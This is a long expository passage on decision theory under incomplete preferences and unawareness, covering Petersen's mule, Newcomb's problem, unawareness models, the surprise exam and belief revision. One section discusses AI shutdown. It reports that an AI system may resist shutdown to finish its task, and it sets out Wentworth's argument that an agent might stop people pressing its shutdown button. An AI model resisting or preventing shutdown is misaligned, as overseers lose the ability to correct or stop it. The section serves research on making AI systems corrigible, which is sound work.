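Expected utility theory also requires preferences to be complete, which means that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make the agent prefer it. Some agents have no preference between two options and still have none after such an improvement. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If we added a handful of hay to the bale, the mule still could not rank them.

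Suppose the mule has a full bale of hay, and someone offers to swap it for water. The mule has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then swap the water for a smaller bale, because it cannot rank those two either. It now has less hay than it started with. Its preferences permitted both swaps without forcing either, even though they contain no cycle.

Petersen sets out two standards for an agent. The weaker is that its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and the stronger is that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He shows that, when there is no uncertainty, even a myopic mule meets the weaker standard as long as its preferences contain no cycle. To meet the stronger one, it needs a further rule, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans and rules out any plan that is worse than another one available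 now, and any it likes exactly as much as a plan it has ruled out. It may follow any remaining plan unless that plan was worse than another at an earlier point.

If the mule foresees both offers, it has three plans: keep the full bale, swap it for water and stop there, or swap it for water and then swap the water for the smaller bale. The smaller bale is worse than the full one, so the mule rules out the third plan and may choose either of the others. Once it has swapped the full bale for water, it can no longer get the full bale back. But it still refuses the smaller bale, because the plan that leads there was worse than another plan it had at the start.

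Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have planned for. Under uncertainty, any plan can turn out badly, so the agent must compare plans by their prospects instead. The result then holds for an agent that keeps reviewing its plans, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. Agents that use a version of the rule with backward induction don't need this condition. In either case, the agent's preferences must stay the same, and it must know which choices may come up and assign a probability to each chance event.

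### When an offer is unforeseen

Petersen also considers an agent that believes a choice is its last but then faces another. If the new choice offers only outcomes the agent already thought it could reach, the agent loses nothing. For example, a mule that has chosen water over a full bale might unexpectedly get the chance to swap the water for the bale. It may keep the water or take the bale, as it could have done at the start.

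An agent may also learn from an unforeseen offer that it has missed something better. Suppose the mule can take a smaller bale on the left or walk to water on the right. It does not know that a full bale stands next to the water. If it takes the smaller bale and then learns of the full one, it will wish it had gone right. Petersen blames this on the mule's lack of awareness, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it were indifferent between the water and the smaller bale.

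In the remaining case, the mule swaps a full bale for water without foreseeing that it will be offered a smaller bale. To be sure it doesn't end up worse off, it has to remember the full bale and refuse the smaller one. Someone who saw only this second choice might conclude that the mule preferred water to hay. Petersen calls this effect, in which an agent's past choices oblige it to choose between options it cannot rank, trammelling.

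He proves that trammelling has a limit. Suppose an agent can rank options within groups, such as amounts of hay and amounts of water, but not across them. However many unforeseen offers it receives, it remains free to choose between the best option in each group. The mule might have to refuse a smaller bale in favour of water, but never the largest bale it knows of.

This result leaves out chance events, which Petersen sets aside for later work, although he doesn't expect them to change his main conclusions. The omission is important for hazards because an unforeseen spill is a chance event, and the robot can't refuse it as the mule can refuse a smaller bale. Petersen has since written a paper on choice without complete preferences, which his CV lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

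### The dispute over AI systems and shutdown

Petersen wrote partly to defend a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An AI system may have reason to resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. Thornley proposed giving AI systems no preference between shutting down earlier and later, so that they would not spend resources on influencing when they shut down. Indifference would be too fragile, because any small advantage of running for longer would give the system a reason to resist. The proposal therefore depends on lasting gaps in the system's preferences.

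In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that such gaps would not last, because an agent could do better by filling them. They imagine having to share a pizza, where each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Wentworth therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they can't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

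They solve this by signing a contract, before any offers arrive, in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, giving 20%, 30% and 50%. Wentworth values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3, so his expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2. Lorell values them at 1, 3 and 2, so his rises from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with similar gaps in its preferences would also have reason to commit itself to more complete ones.

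The contract depends on foreseeing how often each offer will come. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were more common than expected, and 30 points moved that way instead of 10, Lorell's expected utility would fall to 1.9, less than he would have had without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they assume shared beliefs about the offers. They also find it odd that the two in their model look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They think this could still fit a system whose designer or training process shapes its preferences in advance.

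Petersen replied that an agent following his rule already avoids every plan that is worse than another, so no commitment could make it predictably better off by its own standards. In the discussion below his post, Wentworth objected that the agent might pick a plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. If that plan involved keeping the shutdown button unpressed, he argued, the agent would prevent people from pressing it. Petersen emphasized that the agent considered several plans acceptable at the outset, so it would have no reason to make one shutdown time more likely than another. He added that Thornley's proposal included further rules to prevent the agent from interfering with the button.

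By the end of their exchange, they had narrowed the question to whether a capable agent's actual choices would still show a gap. Petersen had not yet formally worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and all of Thornley's. His theorems refute the argument that gaps must lead to avoidable losses, but they don't prove that a system built on them would leave its shutdown button alone.

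### When someone else foresees the choice

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, somebody else predicts what the agent will do. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both. Before the choice, the predictor studied the agent and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

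| | $1,000,000 in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Agents who take only the closed box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who take both receive an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends taking both, because it ranks acts by what they would cause, and taking the open box cannot change what is already in the closed one. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever probability the agent gives to the closed box being full.

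Under the same theory, an agent that knows about the prediction before the predictor makes it should act differently. The agent can still influence what goes in the closed box, and it knows that it will later take both boxes if it does nothing now. Suppose it gives a friend a $2,000 deposit, which the friend will keep if the agent takes the open box. Taking both boxes would then leave the agent $1,000 worse off than taking only the closed one, so it will take only the closed one, and the predictor can work this out. If the predictor remains 99% accurate, the deposit raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so a causal decision theorist should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the arrangement.

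An hour after the prediction, the same deposit would only stop the agent from collecting the $1,000 in the open box, so a causal decision theorist who learns of the problem then has no reason to bind itself.

An agent that suspects it may one day meet such a predictor can commit in advance to taking one box. If committing costs $10, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting such a predictor is above about 1 in 98,000. An agent that has never thought of predictors can't make this calculation. An agent that has thought of them would still limit its commitment to predictions made afterward, because it can't influence earlier ones. If it commits on Monday, it will take one box from a predictor that studies it on Tuesday, but both boxes from an equally accurate predictor that studied it on Sunday.

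Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory, see this dependence on timing as a defect. On their theory, an agent should treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask which output would have the best results wherever that procedure is run. An accurate predictor has in effect already run the procedure to make its prediction, so the agent should take only the closed box, whether it learned of the problem before or after the prediction. It doesn't need a deposit, and it does well even against predictors it couldn't have foreseen. A causal decision theorist has to pay for a commitment and can do so only for the predictors it has thought of.

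Causal decision theorists such as David Lewis reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. If someone takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty, the $1,000,000 was never available to them, and taking only the closed box would have left them with nothing. These theorists also see their advice about the deposit as consistent, because a deposit can bring about the $1,000,000 only if it is made before the prediction. Their case looks stronger if both boxes are transparent, because functional decision theory would still require an agent that can see the $1,000,000 to leave the $1,000 behind.

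In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theorists compare how agents with different decision procedures fare over the whole problem, including the prediction, while causal decision theorists compare the acts open to an agent once the boxes are in front of it. A designer who chooses an AI system's decision procedure before any prediction takes place can influence the prediction, so both theories would favour building a system that takes only one box when it faces later predictors.

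An agent using functional decision theory doesn't need to foresee the prediction, but it still has to know about it when it chooses. Under either theory, an agent that has never heard of the predictor will see $1,000 and a closed box and take both. An accurate predictor will usually have left the closed box empty.

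## Why an agent cannot name its own blind spots

An agent that has never heard of the predictor cannot list it among the things it has overlooked, because to list it the agent would have to think of it, and would then no longer be overlooking it. Economists and logicians have tried to model this kind of unawareness, and many have concluded that the standard model of knowledge cannot represent it.

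### States, events and knowledge

In the standard model, Ω is the set of all states, and an event is any set of states. The event "there is a spill" is the set of states in which there is a spill. For each state ω, P(ω) is the set of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the actual state. The agent knows an event E at ω if every state in P(ω) belongs to E. K(E) is the set of states at which the agent knows E, and ¬K(E) is the set of states at which it doesn't. Both are events, so the agent can also know things about its own knowledge. K(¬K(E)) is the set of states at which the agent knows that it doesn't know E.

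Suppose the robot has thought of spills but cannot see the floor. The floor is in one of two states, dry or wet, and in either case the robot considers both possible. It therefore never knows that the floor is wet. Because this is true in both states, it also knows that it doesn't know.

Economists usually assume that P sorts the states into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. Such an agent always knows what it doesn't know, a property called negative introspection. Dekel and colleagues compare it to a basketball fan who knows every team in the league. He can work out which results he doesn't know by going through every pair of teams and ticking off the results he does know. But if the league is about to set up a team in Toulouse and this has never occurred to him, he doesn't know about the new team and doesn't know that he doesn't know.

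The economist John Geanakoplos tried to represent cases like this by no longer requiring P to sort the states into groups. In his example, a scientist runs a routine experiment. If the ozone layer is disintegrating (state d), she gets an unexpected result and discovers the problem, so P(d) = {d}. If the layer is stable (state s), she gets the result she expected, and it never occurs to her that anything could be wrong with the ozone. She learns nothing from this result, so P(s) = {d, s}.

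State d is the only one in which she knows that the ozone is disintegrating, so K({d}) = {d} and ¬K({d}) = {s}. To know that she doesn't know, she would have to know {s}, which she never does because both P(d) and P(s) contain d. So at s, she doesn't know that the ozone is disintegrating and doesn't know that she doesn't know.

This looks like unawareness, but Dekel and colleagues find it puzzling. At s, the scientist considers d possible, which is odd if disintegrating ozone has never crossed her mind. It is also true in both states that she doesn't know that she doesn't know {d}, so she knows this about herself. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini raised another objection. At s, she doesn't know that the ozone is stable either, but she knows that she doesn't know it. If unawareness means a failure of negative introspection, she is unaware that the ozone might be disintegrating but aware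 that it might be stable.

A stricter definition of unawareness would require ignorance at every level. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) tests this definition on a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, the cat howls. Watson understands either noise but concludes nothing from silence, much as the robot with the scanner concluded nothing from a missing message. On a silent night, he has no knowledge at any level about a human intruder, so he meets the stricter definition. But silence is the only state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody broke in" are the same event. By the stricter definition he is aware of the second, so he must also be aware of the first, which means he is aware of which possibility he is unaware of.

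### The impossibility result

Dekel and colleagues then asked whether any definition of unawareness could avoid such results. They let U(E) stand for the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E, left its definition open, and imposed three conditions on it.

- **Plausibility.** If the agent is unaware of E, it doesn't know E and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- **KU introspection.** The agent never knows that it is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
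- **AU introspection.** If the agent is unaware of E, it is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) is contained in U(U(E)).

One example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who did not foresee when planning his house that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. He didn't know about the problem, and it would be absurd to say that he knew he didn't know. Plausibility concerns failing to think of something, which is different from failing to understand it. A doctor in the 1940s had not thought of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. KU introspection applies only to specific events, so an agent can still be aware that there are things it is unaware of.

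The proof also uses necessitation, the condition that the agent knows Ω. That is, the agent knows whatever is true in every state, such as "there is a spill or there isn't". Any model built from P satisfies necessitation because the states the agent considers possible all belong to Ω. The proof takes six steps.

1. U(E) is contained in U(U(E)). This is AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) is contained in ¬K(¬K(U(E))). This is plausibility, applied to the event U(E) instead of E. If the agent is unaware of its unawareness, it doesn't know that it doesn't know about it.
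3. ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. By KU introspection, there is no state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of E, so "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state.
4. U(E) is therefore contained in ¬K(Ω). Wherever the agent is unaware of E, it fails to know something that is true in every state.
5. ¬K(Ω) is empty. By necessitation, the agent always knows what is true in every state.
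6. U(E) is therefore empty, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

The obvious response is to give up necessitation. A robot that has never thought of spills may not even know that there either is or isn't a spill. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that an unaware agent violates necessitation, so the condition can't be used to refute the standard model. Rathke also proposes a revised version that allows unawareness.

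Dekel and colleagues had already considered weaker conditions. One, monotonicity, requires an agent that knows E to know everything that E implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that doesn't know Ω knows nothing. By step 4, a robot unaware of spills would not even know where the shelves were. Their weakest condition requires only that an agent aware of some event knows the obvious truths about it. For example, a robot aware of the shelves being full must know that they are either full or not full. In the standard model that truth is again Ω, so by step 4 a robot unaware of spills would have to be unaware of shelves and everything else. Any revision of necessitation that keeps the three conditions must therefore allow exceptions even to this weakest condition.

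They argue that the problem arises because the standard model uses each state both as the observer's description of a way the world might be and as the agent's own. The observer's states specify whether there is a spill, but a robot's states should not if it has never thought of spills. The model also identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true. "There is a spill or there isn't" and "the shelves are full or they aren't" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same statement, and the robot cannot know one without knowing the other.

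Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. The proof assumes that the conditions hold in every state, including states included only to describe what the agent cannot rule out. They construct a model with one real state, r, and two imaginary ones, s and t. At r, the agent cannot rule out s or t. At s it considers only t possible, and at t only s. They stipulate that the agent is unaware of the event {s} at r and s, but aware of it at t. All the conditions then hold at r, so the agent can be unaware of something there. KU introspection fails at t, where the agent is sure that s is actual and so "knows" that it is unaware of {s}. This breaks step 3, but the observer never expects the situation described by t to arise.

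Dekel and colleagues cannot easily object to this, because their own suggested repair includes imaginary states in which "there is a spill or there isn't" is not true. The two sides disagree about which rules may fail in such states.

Fritz and Lederman also found a new obstacle, which arises even if the conditions hold only at r. Suppose that an agent aware of "E and F" must be aware of both E and F, and that an agent aware of "not E" must be aware of E. Then an agent aware of any event is aware of every event. If it is aware of E, it is aware of Ω, because E is the same set of states as "E and Ω". It is then aware of the empty event, because Ω is the same set as "not the empty event". But the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F", so the agent is aware of F, for any F. They respond by rejecting the assumption about "and" for two kinds of awareness, attending to something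 and being able to conceive of it. In their model, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same impossible event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", and someone with no concept of a black hole can conceive of the first. An observer can therefore keep a single set of states only by accepting that someone may be aware of "E and F" without being aware of both E and F.

### The owner and the buyer

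Most later models change the state space instead. Schipper compares several of them using a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. A lawsuit would lower the price by $20, and an innovation would raise it by $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit and the buyer only of the innovation. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen, but each knows that the other hasn't thought of it. If each event has a probability of 10%, the owner values a share at $98 and the buyer at $102, so both would gladly trade at $100. An observer who had thought of both events would also value a share at $100.

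*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, 1988) keeps one set of states but gives each agent a list of the statements it is aware of. In the example there are four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation, and neither agent can rule out any of them. The owner's list contains only statements about the lawsuit. An agent implicitly knows every statement that is true in all the states it considers possible, and explicitly knows only the ones that are also on its list. The owner therefore explicitly knows that there will be a lawsuit or there won't, but not that there will be an innovation or there won't, even though both statements are true in every state. The impossibility proof does not apply to explicit knowledge because explicit knowledge depends on the statement itself as well as on the states where it is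 true.

The drawback is that the owner implicitly knows he is unaware of the innovation, because he is unaware of it in all four states. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but isn't aware of it. Some authors interpret implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware of the matter. Schipper objects that whatever made the agent aware might also give it new information.

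Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, use an example to show that even explicit knowledge, as Fagin and Halpern define it, can include facts an agent can't work out. An exam asks a student whether an angle is 30 degrees. She has learned all the geometry she needs, but one rule, about exterior angles, doesn't come to mind. Her implicit knowledge includes the answer because it includes everything that follows from what she has learned, and the question has made her aware of the answer as a possibility. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, although she can't work it out. A robot could similarly count as knowing about a spill that it could infer only from a leaking valve it had never thought of. Kubono and Tojo correct this by treating states as indistinguishable to an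 agent if they differ only in matters it is unaware of.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, use several state spaces instead of one.

| Space | States |
|---|---|
| Both issues | The four combinations of lawsuit or not and innovation or not |
| Lawsuit only | Lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Innovation only | Innovation; no innovation |
| Neither issue | A single state that mentions neither |

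Links connect each state in a richer space to its counterpart in a poorer space, which leaves out an issue. "Lawsuit and innovation", for example, links to "lawsuit" in the lawsuit-only space. Whichever of the four full states is actual, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit-only space possible. At both of these, the buyer considers possible only the state that leaves out both issues. So the owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, but can't know that the buyer has thought of an innovation. He expects the buyer to value a share at exactly $100, and the buyer expects the same of him.

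In this model, an event and its negation together no longer cover all the states, because the states in the lawsuit-only space belong neither to "innovation" nor to "no innovation". This changes step 3 of the proof, because the statement "The owner doesn't know that he is unaware of the innovation" is now true only in states that can describe an innovation. The states the owner considers possible cannot describe one, so he doesn't know that the statement is true. The argument then shows only that he is unaware of the innovation wherever he is unaware of it, which is harmless.

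The model with linked spaces doesn't use implicit knowledge, and the owner could use his part of it to reason about the sale. But in this model awareness depends only on subject matter, so someone who has thought of the lawsuit is aware of every statement about it, however complicated. Fagin and Halpern's lists can leave out the complicated statements, so they are better suited to an agent that overlooks the consequences of what it has considered. Neither model can help the owner discover the innovation. Someone must already have thought of both issues to draw all four states, and if the owner saw the drawing, he would become aware of the innovation.

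### Detecting unawareness from choices

*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2011) shows that an observer can tell whether an agent is unaware of an event or assigns it probability zero, if the agent has enough options to choose between. The test uses null events. An event is null for an agent if changing the outcomes of its options in that event never affects its preferences.

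Suppose a buyer can choose among three long contracts to buy a firm. They differ only in a clause about a lawsuit, which the buyer may have overlooked.

| | Worth to the buyer if there is a lawsuit | Worth to the buyer if there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 |

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers both to contract 3. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but prefers both to contract 1. If the buyer is indifferent between all three, both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" are null. The buyer cannot be assigning probability zero to both, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Schipper proves that if an agent maximises expected utility given what it is aware of, an event and its negation are both null exactly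 when the agent is unaware of the event.

In practice, offering the contracts may spoil the test, since the buyer may notice the clause. Schipper describes an agent that chooses f over g and g over h, but then h over f because something in h has made it aware of a new event. These choices form a cycle like the professor's, although the agent's preferences may have been consistent both before and after it became aware of the event. An observer could infer that the agent had been unaware of something, but not what it was. The agent also cannot run the test on itself, because it would have to think of a lawsuit to write the clause about one.

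The test also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness. To check this fully, an experimenter would have to make people unaware of particular events again, and Schipper doubts that anyone could design such an experiment.

### The surprise examination

People can also be unable to know something they have considered. On Monday, a teacher announces an exam for Tuesday or Wednesday and says the pupils won't know the evening before that it is coming. The pupils argue that this is impossible. If there were no exam on Tuesday, they would know by that evening that it was on Wednesday, so a Wednesday exam would not be a surprise. That leaves only Tuesday, so they would know on Monday evening, and a Tuesday exam would not be a surprise either. The teacher gives the exam on Tuesday, and the pupils are surprised.

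In *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, Chow (1998) counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no consensus. He sets out a version of the pupils' argument with explicit assumptions about knowledge: the pupils know all logical truths and whatever follows from what they know, and nobody can know something false. If the pupils still know on Tuesday evening that the announcement is true, the exam cannot be on Wednesday, because they would be able to work out the day and the announcement would be false. They can see this on Monday. If they also know on Monday that they will still know the announcement is true on Tuesday evening, they can conclude that the exam is on Tuesday, the only other possible day. But according to the announcement, they don't know that. The assumptions contradict one another, so at least one must be wrong.

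Some early replies to the surprise exam paradox found fault with the teacher's announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes how D. J. O'Connor (1948) compared it to "I am not speaking now", which nobody can say truly. But the teacher's announcement came true. Chow discusses the logician Frederic Fitch's version, in which a surprise exam is one whose date the pupils can't deduce from the announcement itself. Fitch proved that this announcement is self-contradictory. Chow replies that the teacher need not have meant it that way, because the exam confirms only that the pupils were surprised.

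W. V. O. Quine (1953) blamed the assumption that the pupils know the announcement is true. If they can't rule out having no exam, an exam on either day will surprise them. According to the encyclopedia, this is too sceptical, because pupils normally learn things from a teacher's announcements, such as what the next lecture will cover, and it isn't clear why this one should be different.

Roy Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988) explains what is different about this announcement. Suppose the teacher has chosen Wednesday. The teacher can then know that "the exam is on Wednesday and the pupils don't know it" is true. The pupils can't know this, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Sorensen calls such a statement a blindspot for the pupils, because it can be true but they cannot know it.

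The announcement is not a blindspot on Monday. It implies that if there is no exam on Tuesday, there will be one on Wednesday and the pupils won't know it, and they can know this conditional on Monday. But if Tuesday passes without an exam, the announcement reduces to the blindspot about Wednesday, so they can no longer know that it is true. The table shows what the pupils cannot rule out each evening, under their initial assumption and under the two philosophers' accounts.

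| | Monday evening | Tuesday evening, if there has been no exam |
|---|---|---|
| The pupils' assumption | Tuesday, Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Quine | Tuesday, Wednesday, no exam | Wednesday, no exam |
| Sorensen | Tuesday, Wednesday | Wednesday, no exam |

On Sorensen's account, an exam on either day would be a surprise, so the announcement is true in both cases that the pupils consider possible on Monday. They therefore know on Monday that it is true, and their mistake is to assume that they will still know this on Tuesday evening.

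People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, and probabilities can show how. Suppose that on Monday the pupils put the chance of an exam on Tuesday at 88%, on Wednesday at 10%, and of no exam at 2%. If there is no exam on Tuesday, the chance of no exam rises to 2/12, or about 17%. Pupils might reasonably ignore the 2% and say they know there will be an exam, but they could hardly ignore 17%. If stubborn pupils were still certain on Tuesday evening that there would be an exam, one on Wednesday would not surprise them, so the announcement would be false if the teacher waited until then.

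Sorensen also devised a version in which no time passes. In a simplified form, two pupils stand one behind the other, and the teacher pins a star to one pupil's back and announces that this pupil won't know who has it. The rear pupil can see the front pupil's back. If the front pupil had no star, the rear pupil would have reason to doubt the announcement, like the class on Tuesday evening. The front pupil therefore can't assume that the rear pupil would still know the announcement was true. In 1986 Sorensen published a stronger version, which he thought his own solution could not handle. *Epistemic blindspot sets*, a talk at the University of Sussex, proposes a solution to this version.

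Others reject one of the rules of reasoning. Immerman, in *Question closure to solve the surprise test*, denies that people always know what they competently deduce from something they know. Rejecting this rule would also block the pupils' argument, but it would make deduction a less reliable source of knowledge everywhere else. Sorensen's account seems better for the ordinary two-day case because it only requires the pupils to lose confidence in an announcement when they have reason to doubt it.

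Unawareness can produce blindspots too. By KU introspection, the robot cannot know that "the robot is unaware of spills", although the sentence can be true and an observer can know it. The pupils also have a blindspot, but they have thought of every possible exam day, so they can give each day a probability and bet on it. If someone remarks that the exam might be on Wednesday, they learn nothing new, whereas a similar remark about spills could make the robot change its route. The pupils can also prepare by revising on Monday evening and, if necessary, again on Tuesday evening. A pupil who missed the announcement and never thought of an exam would have no reason to revise.

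## What an agent should believe after an unforeseen event

A pupil who never thought of an exam learns of it when the teacher hands out the papers, just as a robot that never thought of spills learns of them when it skids. Both must then decide what to believe, but the usual rule for updating beliefs requires a prior probability for the event, which neither had.

### Measuring surprise

Information theory measures the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, the unit is the bit, so an event with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise. The observer put the chance of a spill at 5%, so a spill has −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. The total surprise of independent events is the sum of their individual surprises.

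An agent can learn a lot from an ordinary surprise. Suppose the observer gives a spill a 5% probability and expects the robot's wheels to slip on 90% of trips across a spill and on 1% of trips over a dry floor. The overall probability of slipping is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545. If the wheels slip, the surprise is about 4.2 bits, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of a spill to 0.045 / 0.0545, or about 83%.

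Suppose another robot has the same beliefs about its wheels but gives spills probability zero. Slipping surprises it about 6.6 bits more, but its probability for a spill stays at zero, so it concludes that it slipped on a dry floor. If the robot was also certain that its wheels never slip on a dry floor, the slip itself had probability zero. Surprise grows without limit as probability approaches zero, so by convention the slip is infinitely surprising. Every event with probability zero has this same value, so it doesn't help the robot decide whether to suspect oil, ice or a broken wheel. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because it now divides zero by zero. A robot with no concept of slipping has no probability to put into either formula.

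Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, divide conditionalisation into two requirements: the agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its probabilities conditional on that evidence stay the same. They call the second requirement rigidity. Rigidity keeps learning conservative, because the agent changes its mind only as far as the evidence requires. It also presupposes that the evidence had a positive probability. Most proposals for handling unforeseen events try to preserve something like rigidity where conditionalisation no longer applies.

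### Beliefs held in reserve

One approach gives the agent backup beliefs through a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. The agent has a separate probability distribution for every set of possibilities that the evidence might leave open, including sets that currently have probability zero. Three of the robot's distributions might look like this:

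| What the evidence leaves open | Dry | Oil | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, oil or water | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Oil or water | ruled out | 70% | 30% |
| Water | ruled out | ruled out | 100% |

If a skid rules out a dry floor, the robot moves to the second row. If it then finds that the liquid isn't oil, it moves to the third.

The distributions must agree with ordinary conditioning wherever it applies. Let F be a set of possibilities, G a smaller set inside it and A a set inside G. The probability of A within F must equal the probability of A within G multiplied by the probability of G within F. Under this rule the second row determines the third, but the first doesn't determine the second, because "oil or water" has probability zero in the first row. Both sides of the equation are then zero whatever the second row contains, so the robot could also have had 10% and 90% there.

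In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use this approach to study an agent that may be wrong about what causes what. In one of their examples, a governor in British India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people breed cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before.

In their model of the story, the snake population is 0, 1 or 2. Each point of population reduces the governor's utility by 2, and paying for hunted snakes reduces it by 1. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and his utility is −2. The governor believes that a bounty will make people hunt, reducing the population to 0 and raising his utility to −1. But his model leaves out breeding, which raises the population to 2 and lowers his utility to −5.

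The governor is certain of his model, so he assigns probability zero to the extra snakes. When they appear, he turns to his reserve beliefs, which make him certain of the model with breeding, and he withdraws the bounty. He recovers this easily because Halpern and colleagues have put the true model in his reserve beliefs. If those beliefs had instead attributed the extra snakes to a wet season, he might have kept paying the bounty.

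Halpern and colleagues say that the reserve beliefs describe how the agent will react, and that the agent need not hold them consciously or expect to use them. The system can therefore represent a governor who has never thought of breeding, but he can't use it to come up with the idea.

### When no surprise arrives

The other example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun won't rise. Under the tribe's model, performing the ritual has a utility of 9 and skipping it has a utility of 0. They perform it, the sun rises, and the model's prediction is correct again. If they skipped it once, the sun would still rise, which their model gives probability zero, and they would abandon the model. But they are certain of the model, so they see nothing to learn from skipping the ritual.

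Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. An action and a set of beliefs form a steady state if the action is the best one according to those beliefs, counting the value of what the agent expects to learn, and its results leave the beliefs unchanged. The beliefs must therefore be right about the results of the action the agent takes, but they can be wrong about every other action. The governor also reaches a steady state when he withdraws the bounty, and his beliefs are then true.

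The warehouse robot could reach a false steady state through too much caution. If it were certain that the short route was always wet, it would take the long route on every trip, get 8 each time, and never see the dry floor that would have given it 10. If it were certain that the short route was always dry, it would lose 100 in its first skid and learn that it was wrong. But false confidence can also last if the robot never sees the damage. Its wheels might leak oil onto the floor behind it, so that only later robots skid.

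If each action always has the same result, and the agent's conditional probability system covers the true model, the agent's behaviour must eventually settle into a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one model and there are only finitely many. If results can vary by chance, its behaviour may never settle. Halpern and colleagues imagine an agent that considers two models and chooses repeatedly between left and right.

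| | Right pays | Left pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model favouring right | 75% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Model favouring left | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| The truth | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |

Suppose the agent chooses right. A win multiplies the odds on the model favouring right by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and a loss multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent comes to favour left and switches. The same happens on the left, and the agent keeps switching forever. Each win or loss was quite likely under both models, so no single result is surprising enough to make the agent look for another model.

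Neither the tribe nor this agent suspects that its model is incomplete. An agent that did might try something new just to see what happened.

### Keeping the old ratios

Awareness growth occurs when an agent comes to consider a possibility that was missing from its state space. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the agent should then scale down all its old probabilities, keeping the ratios between them, to make room for the new possibility. They named this rule reverse Bayesianism.

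Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to a clear aisle and 0.2 to a pallet in the way. It then realises that a spill is also possible and assigns that 0.1. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in the same ratio of four to one, so a clear aisle gets 0.72 and a pallet gets 0.18. Conditionalisation works in the opposite direction, which is why this rule is called reverse Bayesianism. If the robot later rules out a spill, it divides 0.72 and 0.18 by 0.9 and returns to 0.8 and 0.2.

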